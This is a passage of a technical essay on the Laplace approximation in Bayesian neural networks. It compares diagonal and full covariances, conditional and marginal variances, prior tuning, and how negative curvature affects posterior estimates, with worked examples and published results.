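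The training loss gives a quick check on whether the prior can be left out. The cross-entropy of one example, −log p, is at least 1 − p, which is at least p(1 − p). With slopes of about 1, the mean training loss is therefore an upper limit on h_ii. If the loss has fallen to 0.0005 and λ is also 0.0005, the data can't contribute more precision than the prior does. Larger slopes raise the limit in proportion to their square.

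In regression with squared error and a known noise variance σ², the factor in place of p(1 − p) is 1/σ², which stays the same however well the network fits.

### Ten heads in ten tosses

We cannot always satisfy the condition by assuming a broader prior, even though that makes α smaller. The coin from the derivation, with its flat prior on the log-odds w, shows why.

After ten heads in ten tosses, the likelihood is p¹⁰, where p is the probability of heads. It keeps rising towards 1 as w increases, so it has no peak at which to measure a curvature. The area under the curve is infinite, so no constant can turn it into a probability distribution, and the posterior is improper. Laplace avoided this problem in his urn example because he put the flat prior on the fraction of white tickets, which must lie between 0 and 1. Ten white tickets in ten draws give a proper posterior with mean 11/12.

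A network that classifies all its training examples correctly has the same problem as the coin. Multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by any number above 1 makes every correct label more probable, so the loss has no minimum. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) identifies another cause, which is that some continuous changes to the weights don't change the network's function. This is one way a model can be singular, and without a penalty on the weights, the posterior's total mass is then often infinite.

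The infinite limit is also a problem in the coding framework of Achille and colleagues, because the divergence KL(Q ‖ P) contains a term that grows with the logarithm of the prior's standard deviation. This term doesn't depend on Q, so the best noise distribution Q still has a limit, but the bounds on test error that contain the divergence become useless.

With a Gaussian prior, the coin's posterior has a peak. The slopes of the log-likelihood and log-prior cancel there, so 10(1 − p) = αw. The data's curvature at the peak is therefore 10p(1 − p) = αwp. Since the prior's precision is α, the data contribute wp times as much precision as the prior. This ratio grows very slowly as the prior broadens.

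| Prior standard deviation | Peak of w | Data's precision ÷ prior's | Laplace variance | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 5.2 | 16.1 | 31.8 |
| 100 | 9.28 | 9.3 | 972 | 3,574 |

With the narrowest prior, α makes up 42% of the precision, which is too much to leave out, but the Laplace variance is within 4% of the exact one. With the broadest prior, α makes up only about 10%, but the Laplace variance is too small by a factor of 3.7. The prior would need a standard deviation of about 31,000 for the data to contribute 20 times as much precision as the prior. The likelihood is nearly flat over most of the posterior's range, so its curvature at the peak describes very little of the posterior.

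In a network, the error can also be in the opposite direction if the loss is flat near the trained weights but rises further out. Suppose the mean loss for the weight with h_ii = 0.000001 in the first table also contains a term 0.001δ⁴, where δ is the distance from the trained value. This term adds nothing to the second derivative at δ = 0, so the Laplace approximation ignores it. With α = 25, one standard deviation is 0.2, and at that distance the term adds 0.08 to the posterior's energy. With α = 0.01, the standard deviation grows to about 4.1 and the term adds almost 14,000, so the approximation places most of its probability on weights that fit the data very badly.

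The broad-prior assumption therefore conflicts with the quadratic assumption along flat directions, where only the prior keeps the weights close to the peak. Broadening the prior lets the Gaussian extend into regions where nobody has measured the loss. Along steep directions the two assumptions are compatible, because the data keep the weights close to the peak whatever the prior is.

### Choosing the prior precision after training

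Users of the Laplace approximation usually tune the prior variance rather than assume a very broad prior or accept the α implied by weight decay. Daxberger and colleagues note that tuning usually improves results and can be done after training, with the weights fixed. One method is to try several values and keep the one that gives held-out data the highest likelihood, sometimes with a set of unfamiliar inputs as an additional check. The other is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. Daxberger and colleagues consider this second method more principled and use it by default in their software, and it needs no held-out data.

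In the Laplace approximation, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

−N L(θ*) − (α/2)‖θ*‖² + (W/2) log α − ½ log det(NH + αI),

where W is the number of weights and det is the determinant. Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero, with θ* and H fixed, gives

1/α = ‖θ*‖²/γ.

The left side is the prior variance. The right side is the usual estimate of it from the trained weights, except that the sum of squares is divided by the effective number of parameters, γ, instead of W. When the prior has pulled the weights to zero along flat directions, those directions add almost nothing to ‖θ*‖² or γ, so they have little effect on the estimate.

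MacKay's *Hyperparameters* shows why the divisor matters. Four widgets each have an unknown property, and measurements with a noise standard deviation of 1 give 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The formula gives α = 0.124, with estimates of about ±2.8 and ±2.5 and error bars of 0.9. Adding four unmeasured widgets doesn't change γ, so α and the estimates stay the same. A rival method averages over α first and then fits a Gaussian at the peak, which in effect divides by the total number of parameters. It gives a reasonable α of 0.145 for four widgets but 79.2 for eight. With eight, the estimates for the measured widgets shrink to about ±0.04, with error bars of only 0.11. A network with many flat directions resembles the case with eight widgets.

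The marginal likelihood determines α only roughly. The uncertainty in log α is about √(2/γ), so a handful of well-determined directions fixes α to within about a factor of two. When MacKay fitted a curve with 60 adjustable coefficients to 37 points in *Bayesian interpolation*, the most probable α was 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation range from 1.3 to 5.0. Minimising the error on two held-out sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, determined α less clearly.

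Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, finds that tuning by marginal likelihood conflicts with stochastic optimisation, early stopping and normalisation layers. Stochastic optimisation and early stopping can leave the weights away from the minimum that the formula assumes. A normalisation layer cancels the overall scale of the weights before it, so ‖θ*‖² depends partly on a scale that has no effect on the network's outputs.

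A tuned α generally differs from Nλ, and N h_ii has to exceed the tuned value for the prior to be left out. Identifying the weights that meet this condition therefore requires knowing α as well as the Hessian diagonal.

### Leaving out the Hessian instead

Zhdanov and colleagues tried the opposite simplification and kept only the prior. In *Unveiling Empirical Pathologies of Laplace Approximation for Uncertainty Estimation* (2024, first posted in 2023), they applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer of ResNet-18 image classifiers and compared covariances based on curvature with the prior covariance, I/α. They tested how well the network's uncertainty distinguished unfamiliar images from images like the training data. The scores below are the percentage of pairs in which the unfamiliar image received the higher uncertainty, averaged over three training runs. "Near" unfamiliar images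 resemble the training data more than "far" ones do.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | KFAC | Empirical Fisher | Prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.02 | 89.54 | 90.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.73 | 92.09 | 92.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.30 | 81.66 | 81.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.77 | 80.17 | 80.79 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 81.73 | 81.86 | 81.88 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 88.94 | 89.45 | 89.45 |

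KFAC is a curvature approximation that keeps correlations within a layer, and the empirical Fisher uses squared gradients at the training labels. A third version using the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) scored between the two in every row. The prior alone came first or tied for first in five of the six tests. Calibration on familiar images was about the same for all methods.

The prior alone outperformed the empirical Fisher by at most 0.62 points, while the standard deviations between runs range from about 0.1 to 0.8. On ImageNet-200 it also did worse than using the network's highest class probability, which scored 83.34 and 90.13. The results support the claim that curvature added little in these tests, but they do little to show that removing it improves performance.

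Vanishing curvature may explain part of the pattern. For a confident prediction, the GGN contains the factor p(1 − p), while the empirical Fisher contains the much smaller factor (1 − p)². At p = 0.99, these factors are 0.0099 and 0.0001. The empirical Fisher therefore leaves the covariance closer to the prior's, and it also gave the closest scores. Daxberger and colleagues had already found that the empirical Fisher detects unfamiliar inputs better than the GGN, although the GGN tended to do better on familiar ones.

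Zhdanov and colleagues also state that they tuned α by marginal likelihood for all methods. If H is zero, however, the log α and determinant terms cancel, and the marginal likelihood keeps rising as α falls to zero. The value they used must have come from a calculation that included a Hessian or from a search that stopped before reaching zero, but they don't explain which.

A covariance of I/α gives every weight the same variance, so it contains no information about which weights the data determine. If it detects unfamiliar images as well as the Hessian does, good performance on that task is no evidence that the Hessian diagonal measures the precision of individual weights. Diagonal approximations performed significantly worse than KFAC in experiments by Daxberger and colleagues.

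Two works from 2024 keep the curvature and improve the treatment of the prior. Antorán Cabiscol tunes the prior with samples from the approximate posterior, which avoids computing the determinant, and applies the method to a network with 25 million weights and 1.2 million training images without treating any weights as independent. Cinquin and colleagues argue that a Gaussian of equal width for every weight is a poor default because it builds in mistaken assumptions about the posterior and behaves badly in deep networks. They instead put a prior on the network's function, for example that it is smooth or periodic. Their method did better than the alternatives where such knowledge was available and stayed competitive elsewhere. It replaces αI with a full matrix, so the prior's contribution differs from weight to weight and no single threshold for h_ii exists.

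## Does a diagonal entry give the variance of its weight?

Suppose the Laplace approximation is exact, so that the posterior is a Gaussian with precision matrix A = NH + αI. The diagonal entry A_ii = N h_ii + α is the precision of weight i when all the other weights are fixed, so its inverse is the conditional variance of weight i. The marginal variance, which allows the other weights to vary too, is the i-th diagonal entry of A⁻¹. The two variances are equal only if the off-diagonal entries in row i of A are all zero.

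### Conditional and marginal variance

Let δ_i be the displacement of weight i from the MAP estimate. The terms of the posterior's energy that contain δ_i are

½ A_ii δ_i² + δ_i Σ_{j≠i} A_ij δ_j.

If the other weights stay fixed, the sum in the second term is constant, so the term is linear in weight i. It moves the parabola's lowest point without changing its curvature. The conditional variance is therefore 1/A_ii, whatever values the other weights have.

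An example with two weights shows how different the marginal variance can be. Let the precision matrix be

| | weight 1 | weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **weight 1** | 100 | 95 |
| **weight 2** | 95 | 100 |

The conditional variance of each weight is 1/100 = 0.01, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. The determinant is 100² − 95² = 975, so each weight's marginal variance, the diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, is 100/975, or about 0.103. The marginal standard deviation is about 0.32, and the marginal precision is 9.75, compared with a conditional precision of 100.

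Linear regression gives this matrix when two inputs are nearly identical. Suppose there are 100 examples, the noise variance is 1, the prior is flat, each input has a mean square of 1, and the product of the two inputs averages 0.95. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.10 for the sum of the weights and 0.63 for their difference. Raising weight 1 by 0.3 alone adds 4.5 to the energy, but lowering weight 2 by 0.285 at the same time reduces the increase to 0.44.

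The marginal variance is never smaller than the conditional variance, because it equals the conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional mean. In the example, the conditional mean of weight 1 falls by 0.95 for each unit increase in weight 2, so its variance is 0.95² × 0.103 ≈ 0.093. This is added to the conditional variance of 0.01.

A diagonal entry of A is a weighted average of A's eigenvalues, and the marginal variance is the average of their inverses with the same weights. Here the eigenvalues are 195 and 5, which average 100. Their inverses, 0.005 and 0.2, average 0.103, about ten times the 0.01 obtained by inverting the diagonal entry. A large Hessian diagonal entry shows that a weight takes part in some steep direction, but the weight may also take part in flat directions, which dominate the variance.

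If H has no negative eigenvalues, the marginal variance also can't exceed the prior variance, so it lies between 1/(N h_ii + α) and 1/α. These bounds can be far apart. In the earlier case of 1,000 weights that share one steep direction equally, with N = 50,000, α = 25 and h_ii = 0.01 for every weight, the bounds are 0.0019 and 0.04, and the marginal variance is 0.03996. The data have reduced each weight's variance by 0.1%, whereas calculating it from the diagonal entry alone would give a reduction of 95%. As the prior broadens, 1/(N h_ii + α) approaches 0.002 while the marginal variance grows without limit.

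Conditional variances can also put the weights in the wrong order. If we add a third weight to the two-weight example, with precision 50 and no correlation with the others, its conditional and marginal variances are both 0.02. That is the largest conditional variance of the three weights but the smallest marginal variance. The order matters for a method that Daxberger and colleagues describe, which treats only the weights with the largest marginal variances as uncertain. They mention inverting the diagonal entries as one shortcut for estimating those variances, but in this example it would choose the third weight first.

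### What does mean-field inference return?

A mean-field approximation treats all weights as independent, so it needs only a mean and a variance for each. Variational inference usually fits them by minimising KL(Q ‖ P), where Q is the approximation and P is now the posterior. This is the earlier objective for noisy weights with β = 1, and for a Gaussian posterior it again gives weight i the variance 1/A_ii. The off-diagonal entries drop out because independent displacements of two weights have an average product of zero. The result is the conditional variance, even though the method never holds the other weights fixed. An independent Gaussian with the marginal variances would extend far up the sides of a diagonal valley, where P has very little probability, and this divergence penalises that heavily.

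Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(P ‖ Q), gives a different answer. The part that depends on the variance s_i of weight i is

½ log s_i + Σ_ii / (2 s_i),

where Σ = A⁻¹, and the minimum is at s_i = Σ_ii, the marginal variance. This direction penalises Q for missing places where P has probability. It is harder to use because it requires averages over the posterior, but anyone who has posterior samples can find the same answer by computing the variance of each weight across them.

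For a Gaussian posterior, the mean-field variance equals 1/(N h_ii + α) because both leave out the same correlations between weights. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that either one is the marginal variance.

### From weights to predictions

A diagonal covariance also gives the wrong uncertainty for quantities that depend on several weights. The table shows the variances of the sum and the difference of the two weights in the first example.

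| Covariance | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse of A | 0.010 | 0.40 |
| Independent weights, conditional variances | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Independent weights, marginal variances | 0.205 | 0.205 |

Both diagonal versions give the well-determined sum and the poorly determined difference the same variance. The conditional variances make the difference look 20 times too certain and the sum about half as certain as it is. The marginal variances make the sum look about 20 times too uncertain and the difference about twice as certain as it is.

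The errors grow with the number of weights. In the example with 1,000 weights, a random draw from the full Gaussian raises the summed loss by 0.5 on average. A draw from independent Gaussians with the conditional variances raises it by 476, or about 0.01 per training example. The independent Gaussians are narrower along every weight's axis, but their samples fit the data much worse because they vary more in the steep direction, while samples from the full Gaussian vary mostly in the 999 flat ones.

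This may help explain an observation by Daxberger and colleagues. In trained networks, applying the Laplace approximation to the last layer alone usually worked better than applying it to all the weights, which they attribute to less underfitting.

### MacKay's objection and the argument from depth

MacKay rejected the diagonal approximation for neural networks in 1992, calling it "no good because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters". Researchers then developed approximations that keep some or all of the correlations, but they need considerably more computing resources. For a layer with K inputs and K outputs, a full covariance matrix has about K⁴/2 separate entries, while a mean-field approximation has K² variances.

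Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that the objection is based on shallow networks. They start from the premise that most applications need good predictions, not a good distribution over the weights. A deep network can turn independent weights into correlated effects on its output, so it may not need correlations between the weights.

The smallest example is a linear network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

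f(x) = u (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂).

The effective coefficients of the inputs are uv₁ and uv₂. If u, v₁ and v₂ are independent with mean 1 and variances 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, the coefficients have a correlation of 0.95 because both contain u. If the mean of v₂ is −1 instead, the correlation is −0.95, the same as between the two weights in the regression example.

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this by proving that if a linear network has at least three layers of independent weights, every pair of effective coefficients can be correlated. Three layers can also reproduce any matrix-variate Gaussian, the family of distributions that KFAC uses within a layer. For networks with piecewise-linear activations, they prove a weaker version that holds near a given input and requires activations that are never zero. This excludes ReLU, but they expect the result to hold for ReLU networks in practice.

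Their most general theorem concerns regression networks with two hidden layers. If the second hidden layer is wide enough, some mean-field distribution over the weights gives predictions whose distribution is as close as desired to the true one, under mild conditions on the activations and the true predictive distribution. The construction uses some weights as a source of randomness and the rest to transform it into the required distribution.

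The theorem guarantees that such a mean-field distribution exists, but not that variational inference will find it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the construction may need an enormously wide network and very small weight variances, both of which can score badly on the objective that variational inference optimises.

The theorem also doesn't cover the variance of an individual weight under the true posterior. In the example with one hidden unit, the data can determine only the products uv₁ and uv₂, so doubling u and halving v₁ and v₂ leaves the fit unchanged. In the true posterior, u and the other two weights are therefore strongly correlated, even though independent weights can produce useful predictions. Because the theorem is about predictions, it doesn't resolve MacKay's objection, which was about correlations between parameters.

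### Do the correlations fade with depth?

Farquhar and colleagues also measured the posterior over weights. They trained networks with one to ten hidden layers to separate two interlocking crescents of points, using 500 training examples. Every network had about 1,000 weights, so the deeper ones were narrower. For each depth they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) 20 times, collected 1,000 samples per run, and fitted one Gaussian with a full covariance matrix and one with a diagonal covariance matrix.

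They measured how much farther the samples were from the diagonal Gaussian than from the full one, and also the divergence KL(full ‖ diagonal). Both errors were large in shallow networks and almost disappeared in deep ones, for linear networks and for networks with ReLU or either of two leaky versions of ReLU.

The second measure is closely related to the gap between conditional and marginal variance. The description of the diagonal fit is garbled, since it sets a precision matrix equal to the inverse of a precision. But the aim was to imitate variational inference, which suggests that the diagonal Gaussian has the conditional variances. In that case the divergence equals

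½ Σ_i (r_i − 1) − ½ (Σ_i log A_ii − log det A),

where r_i is the marginal variance of weight i divided by its conditional variance. In the two-weight example r_i is 10.3 and the divergence is 8.1. It is zero only when A is diagonal, so a value near zero would mean that the diagonal entries do give the marginal variances.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. An ordinary covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 samples has at most 999 non-zero eigenvalues, so in about 1,000 dimensions its inverse depends strongly on how the software stabilises the matrix. The chains also started from the optimum of a mean-field model, and the fits covered only one peak of the posterior, so the experiment tested independence where it was most likely to hold. Farquhar and colleagues describe their finding as evidence that deep networks have some approximately mean-field modes, not that all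 modes are.

The deeper networks may also look mean-field because the data barely changed their posteriors. ReLU networks with one to four hidden layers classified at least 99% of test points correctly, but those with ten layers classified only 74.6% correctly. The prior treats the weights as independent, so a posterior close to it will look mean-field for that reason alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error also fell with depth in one of the leaky ReLU networks, which still had 99.5% accuracy at ten layers.

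### Diagonal and fuller covariances in larger networks

Nobody can compare exact posteriors for large image classifiers in this way, so the evidence comes mostly from predictions. One common test uses SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. SWAG continues to train a network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a constant learning rate, saves the weights at intervals, and fits a Gaussian to the saved copies. The diagonal version uses each weight's variance across the copies. The full version averages this diagonal with a low-rank covariance matrix that includes correlations between weights.

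Farquhar and colleagues compared the two versions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using residual networks of seven depths. They found no observable difference in accuracy or log-likelihood. They also collected published results for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs:

| Network | SWAG covariance | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
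| DenseNet-161 | diagonal | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | low-rank plus diagonal | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | diagonal | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | low-rank plus diagonal | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

They describe the diagonal version's log-likelihood and calibration as marginally worse. That is fair for the log-likelihood, but including correlations more than halved the calibration error in both networks. Maddox and colleagues also found that the version with correlations was generally better calibrated.

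The two versions also differ greatly in weight space, even on CIFAR-100, where their predictions are similar. Maddox and colleagues examined the directions in which the saved weights of a 164-layer network trained on that dataset varied most. SWAG's variance along these directions matched the width of the loss valley well, while the diagonal version had almost no variance there. A diagonal covariance spreads the same total variance over millions of directions, leaving little for any one of them.

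SWAG provides only indirect evidence about the Hessian diagonal, because the diagonal of its covariance matrix contains the marginal variances of the SGD iterates, while the diagonal Laplace approximation uses conditional variances from the curvature.

Results from variational training don't carry over easily to Laplace approximations either. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, a mean-field method called VOGN reached 67.4% accuracy and was better calibrated than a method with KFAC-style correlations, which reached 66.4%. But VOGN trains the weights and their variances together, so it can move towards a region where treating the weights as independent does little harm. A Laplace approximation applied after ordinary training has to use whatever minimum that training found.

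Daxberger and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing many versions of the Laplace approximation on standard image sets. They advise against the diagonal versions, which did worse than KFAC. The table gives results for a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The last column gives the detection score from the earlier comparison with the prior alone, but as a fraction instead of a percentage.

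| Covariance | Accuracy | Test log-likelihood | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | −0.302 | 0.832 |
| KFAC | 89.9% | −0.282 | 0.836 |
| Full | 89.8% | −0.285 | 0.876 |

The diagonal version has the worst log-likelihood, by several times the standard errors of 0.004 to 0.005. It detects unfamiliar images as well as KFAC does, and the full matrix is clearly better than both. KFAC leaves out correlations between layers, so those correlations may matter for detection. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the covariance, because tuning the prior during training also gave each version a different network.

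*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) cites the same study as finding that diagonal and last-layer versions often match or exceed more faithful ones. The study supports this for the last layer but not for the diagonal. On FashionMNIST, the diagonal ties with KFAC on one measure, but the study overall recommends more faithful versions over the diagonal.

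### Shallow and very wide networks

Mean-field approximations fail more clearly in some kinds of network. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by Foong and colleagues (2020) about ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If a mean-field network's predictions have low uncertainty for two separate groups of inputs, they can't have very high uncertainty between them, even if there is no training data there.

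Farquhar and colleagues note that the result applies only along certain lines through the input space and weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, the bound allows the variance in the gap to be 1,024 times the average at the edges. Foong and colleagues also proved that two hidden layers remove the limitation in principle. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers on one-dimensional data with a gap, its uncertainty rose in the gap, though less than HMC's.

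Mean-field approximations can fail in a different way in very wide networks, even deep ones. Coker and colleagues consider regression with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function (one where φ(−z) = −φ(z)), such as tanh. They prove that, for any fixed data set and any depth, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the width grows, apart from a constant offset that the output bias can still learn.

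The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer of M units. In the paper's setup, the output is the sum of the hidden units' contributions divided by √M. Under a mean-field distribution, a unit's average contribution is its average output weight times its average activation. An odd activation averages zero if the incoming weights are centred on zero, so to fit the data, both layers' average weights have to move away from zero. This raises the divergence from the prior, because the divergence includes half the sum of the squared means. For a given divergence, the size of the average output is at most a constant multiple of 1/√M. The divergence of the best approximation stays bounded as M grows, so the best approximation's average output shrinks to zero. The true posterior avoids this because under it, each output weight can be correlated with the incoming weights of the same unit.

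In an experiment with two training points whose targets were −1 and 1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width exceeded 1,000. The theoretical bounds are much looser and constrain networks of ordinary width very little. Coker and colleagues construct a counterexample showing that the theorem fails for ReLU. Even so, their ReLU networks also fitted the data less well as they became wider.

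A diagonal Laplace approximation can't fail in quite this way, because its centre stays at the trained weights. The theorem still shows that correlations can contain nearly all of what a network has learned from the data, however deep the network is.

### Is the Hessian nearly diagonal in blocks?

The gap between the variances would be small if the off-diagonal entries were weak enough. Grünefeld and colleagues cite two results that seem to suggest they are, both about the Fisher information matrix, which equals the GGN for the usual losses. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2019) proved that in deep networks with random weights, the matrix is approximately block-diagonal, with one block for each hidden unit. Entries outside the blocks shrink as 1/√n, where n is the width of a layer. Dauncey and colleagues (2024) found that within a block, the diagonal entries were about five times as large as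 the others.

Grünefeld and colleagues infer that the correlations matter less as networks grow, but many small off-diagonal entries can have a large combined effect. Suppose a block of 1,000 weights has equal curvature in 25 random directions and none in the other 975. Its off-diagonal entries are typically a fifth the size of the diagonal ones, as in the measurements by Dauncey and colleagues. With N h_ii = 500 and α = 25, each weight has a conditional variance of 0.0019 but a marginal variance of about 0.039, 20 times as large. Similarly, entries that shrink as 1/√n can still have a growing total effect if their number increases in proportion to n.

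A sufficient condition must involve whole rows of A. If the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in every row sum to at most ρ times the diagonal entry, with ρ < 1, then each weight's marginal variance is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times its conditional variance. At ρ = 0.1, the two differ by at most 11%. The block of 1,000 weights does not meet this condition, because in a typical row this sum is more than 100 times the diagonal entry.

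We can also check individual weights without inverting the whole matrix. Let b be a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The solution x of Ax = b is column i of A⁻¹, and its entry x_i is the marginal variance of weight i. An iterative solver needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much compute as a few gradient calculations, but it may need many steps when α is small compared with the largest eigenvalues. Solving for a few hundred randomly chosen weights would show how far 1/(N h_ii + α) understates their variances.

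## What is computed when the trained network is not at a minimum?

The derivation of the Laplace precision assumed that the gradient of the posterior's energy is zero at the trained weights and that the energy curves upwards in every direction, but training rarely achieves either condition.

Let θ̃ be the weights at which training stopped, g the gradient of the energy there and A its matrix of second derivatives. If g isn't zero but A has only positive eigenvalues, the fitted parabola still has a lowest point, at θ̃ − A⁻¹g. A Gaussian centred on θ̃ then has the wrong mean, but its precision matrix is still A. The error can be large even when the gradient of the regularised mean loss is small. In the running example, with N = 50,000 and α = 25, a weight with h_ii = 0.01 has a precision of 525. If the regularised mean loss has a slope of 0.001 along that weight, the energy has a slope of 50.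 With the other weights fixed, the parabola's lowest point is 50/525 ≈ 0.095 from θ̃, or 2.2 standard deviations.

Negative curvature can make the Gaussian impossible, because a Gaussian's precision must be positive in every direction. The precision along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue e_k is N e_k + α, which is negative if e_k is below −λ, where λ = α/N. With λ = 0.0005 and a prior precision α of 25, an eigenvalue of −0.0001 gives a precision of 20, which is valid but lower than the prior's, while an eigenvalue of −0.001 gives −25, which is invalid.

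### How far from a minimum does training stop?

*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracks the size of the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. It fell during training on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for GPT-2 and rose on ImageNet, although the optimisers were still making progress. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) also reports rising gradients for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for a language model. The language model's gradients rose in a run of 200 billion tokens, but a run of 10 billion was too short to show this. A correction to the training algorithm removed the rapid rise at the end of the ImageNet run, but a slower increase remained.

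The loss of some networks has no minimum, because shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer lowers the weight-decay penalty without changing the fit. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that the gradient of such a loss can be zero only where those weights are all zero.

Negative curvature also persists. Sagun and colleagues trained small networks well past the point where the loss levelled off and still found negative eigenvalues, though these were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. Eigenvalues this small may still matter. If the largest eigenvalue is 10, a negative one with a thousandth of that magnitude is still 20 times the running example's λ in magnitude.

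*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) reports that, after the rescaling that the optimiser applies, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and significantly larger at 1,024. The spectra changed little between the halfway point and the end of training, so training somewhat longer would probably not have removed the negative eigenvalues. Faller and Martin (2025) write in *Optimal Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* that a fully trained network usually ends up at a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

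### Where negative curvature comes from

Applying the chain rule twice to the mean loss splits its Hessian into two parts:

H = G + R,

G = (1/N) Σ_n J_nᵀ Λ_n J_n,

R = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_c r_nc ∇²f_c(x_n).

Here f_c(x_n) is the network's c-th output for example n, before any conversion to probabilities, and J_n contains the first derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. Λ_n is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, which is diag(p) − ppᵀ for cross-entropy and 1/σ² for squared error. The factor r_nc is the prediction error, which in a classifier is the predicted probability of class c, minus 1 if c is the correct label, and in regression is (f − y)/σ².

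The GGN, G, has no negative eigenvalues because Λ_n has none, so all negative curvature comes from the residual term R. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues grew linearly with the training loss, which is consistent with R being weighted by prediction errors.

R vanishes if the outputs are linear in the weights or if the network fits every example perfectly. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound it between these extremes. If no output has a second derivative larger than β in any direction, then no eigenvalue of the summed residual term NR exceeds β times the sum of the absolute prediction errors. (Their printed bound squares the left side, which appears to be a slip, since the triangle inequality gives the version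 without the square.)

R can also vanish when individual predictions are wrong. Suppose 70% of the labels for some input are "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. The errors are −0.3 for 70% of the labels and 0.7 for the rest, so they average to zero. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) uses this argument for a model that matches the true probabilities at every input, with the loss averaged over the whole population. In a finite training set most inputs have only one label, so the errors cannot cancel exactly.

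A network with two weights shows what R does to the posterior. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, include code for the network

f(x) = θ₂ ReLU(θ₁x − 1),

with training examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a prior precision of 0.2 and trained weights θ₁ = 1.656 and θ₂ = 1.042. We take the noise variance to be one. At x = −1 the unit is off and contributes no curvature. At x = 1 the output is 0.683, so the error is −0.317. Since f = θ₂(θ₁ − 1) there, its only non-zero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1. R therefore changes only the off-diagonal entry.

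| | Using the Hessian | Using the GGN |
|---|---|---|
| Precision matrix, diagonal entries | 1.29, 0.63 | 1.29, 0.63 |
| Precision matrix, off-diagonal entry | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Conditional variances | 0.78, 1.59 | 0.78, 1.59 |
| Marginal variances | 0.93, 1.90 | 1.84, 3.75 |

The conditional variances are identical, but the GGN doubles the marginal variances. The difference is more serious earlier in training. At θ₁ = 1.1 and θ₂ = 0.1, the error is −0.99 and both diagonal entries of the precision matrix are 0.21, which looks valid. But the full Hessian gives an off-diagonal entry of −0.98, so the precision matrix has an eigenvalue of −0.77. A positive diagonal is therefore not evidence that a network has reached a minimum.

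### Why the two diagonals agree in ReLU networks

The diagonals match in this example because, as noted earlier, the output of a ReLU network without normalisation layers is piecewise linear in any single weight. To derive this, suppose we fix which units are on and which are off for a given input. Each output is then a sum over paths through the network, where each path starts at an input or a bias and contributes the product of the weights along it. In a feedforward network a path passes through each layer at most once, so it contains any particular weight w at most once. Collecting the paths that contain w gives

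f = a + b w,

where a and b depend only on the input and the other weights. The second derivative of f with respect to w is therefore zero. Every diagonal entry of R is zero too, however large the prediction errors are, so h_ii = G_ii ≥ 0.

The diagonal entries of R also add up to the sum of its eigenvalues. In these networks that sum is zero, so R has at least one negative eigenvalue unless it is the zero matrix.

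Convolutional layers preserve the identity because they reuse each weight across image positions only within a single layer, so no path contains the same weight twice. The identity does not hold for recurrent networks because they apply the same weights at successive steps. After two steps, an output may contain w²x, whose second derivative with respect to w is 2x.

The identity also requires that no unit be exactly at its kink, where it switches between on and off. The slope b jumps there, and ordinary differentiation does not account for the jump. Moving a weight by one posterior standard deviation may take many of the 50,000 examples across a kink, so the curvature of the loss over that distance can differ from the value on either diagonal.

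Other common components make the output curved in a single weight:

- With a smooth activation φ, such as tanh, the function f = u φ(vx) has second derivative u x² φ″(vx) with respect to v.
- An attention layer computes weighted averages whose weights come from a softmax, a ratio of exponentials. The parameters that produce its queries and keys are inside those exponentials.
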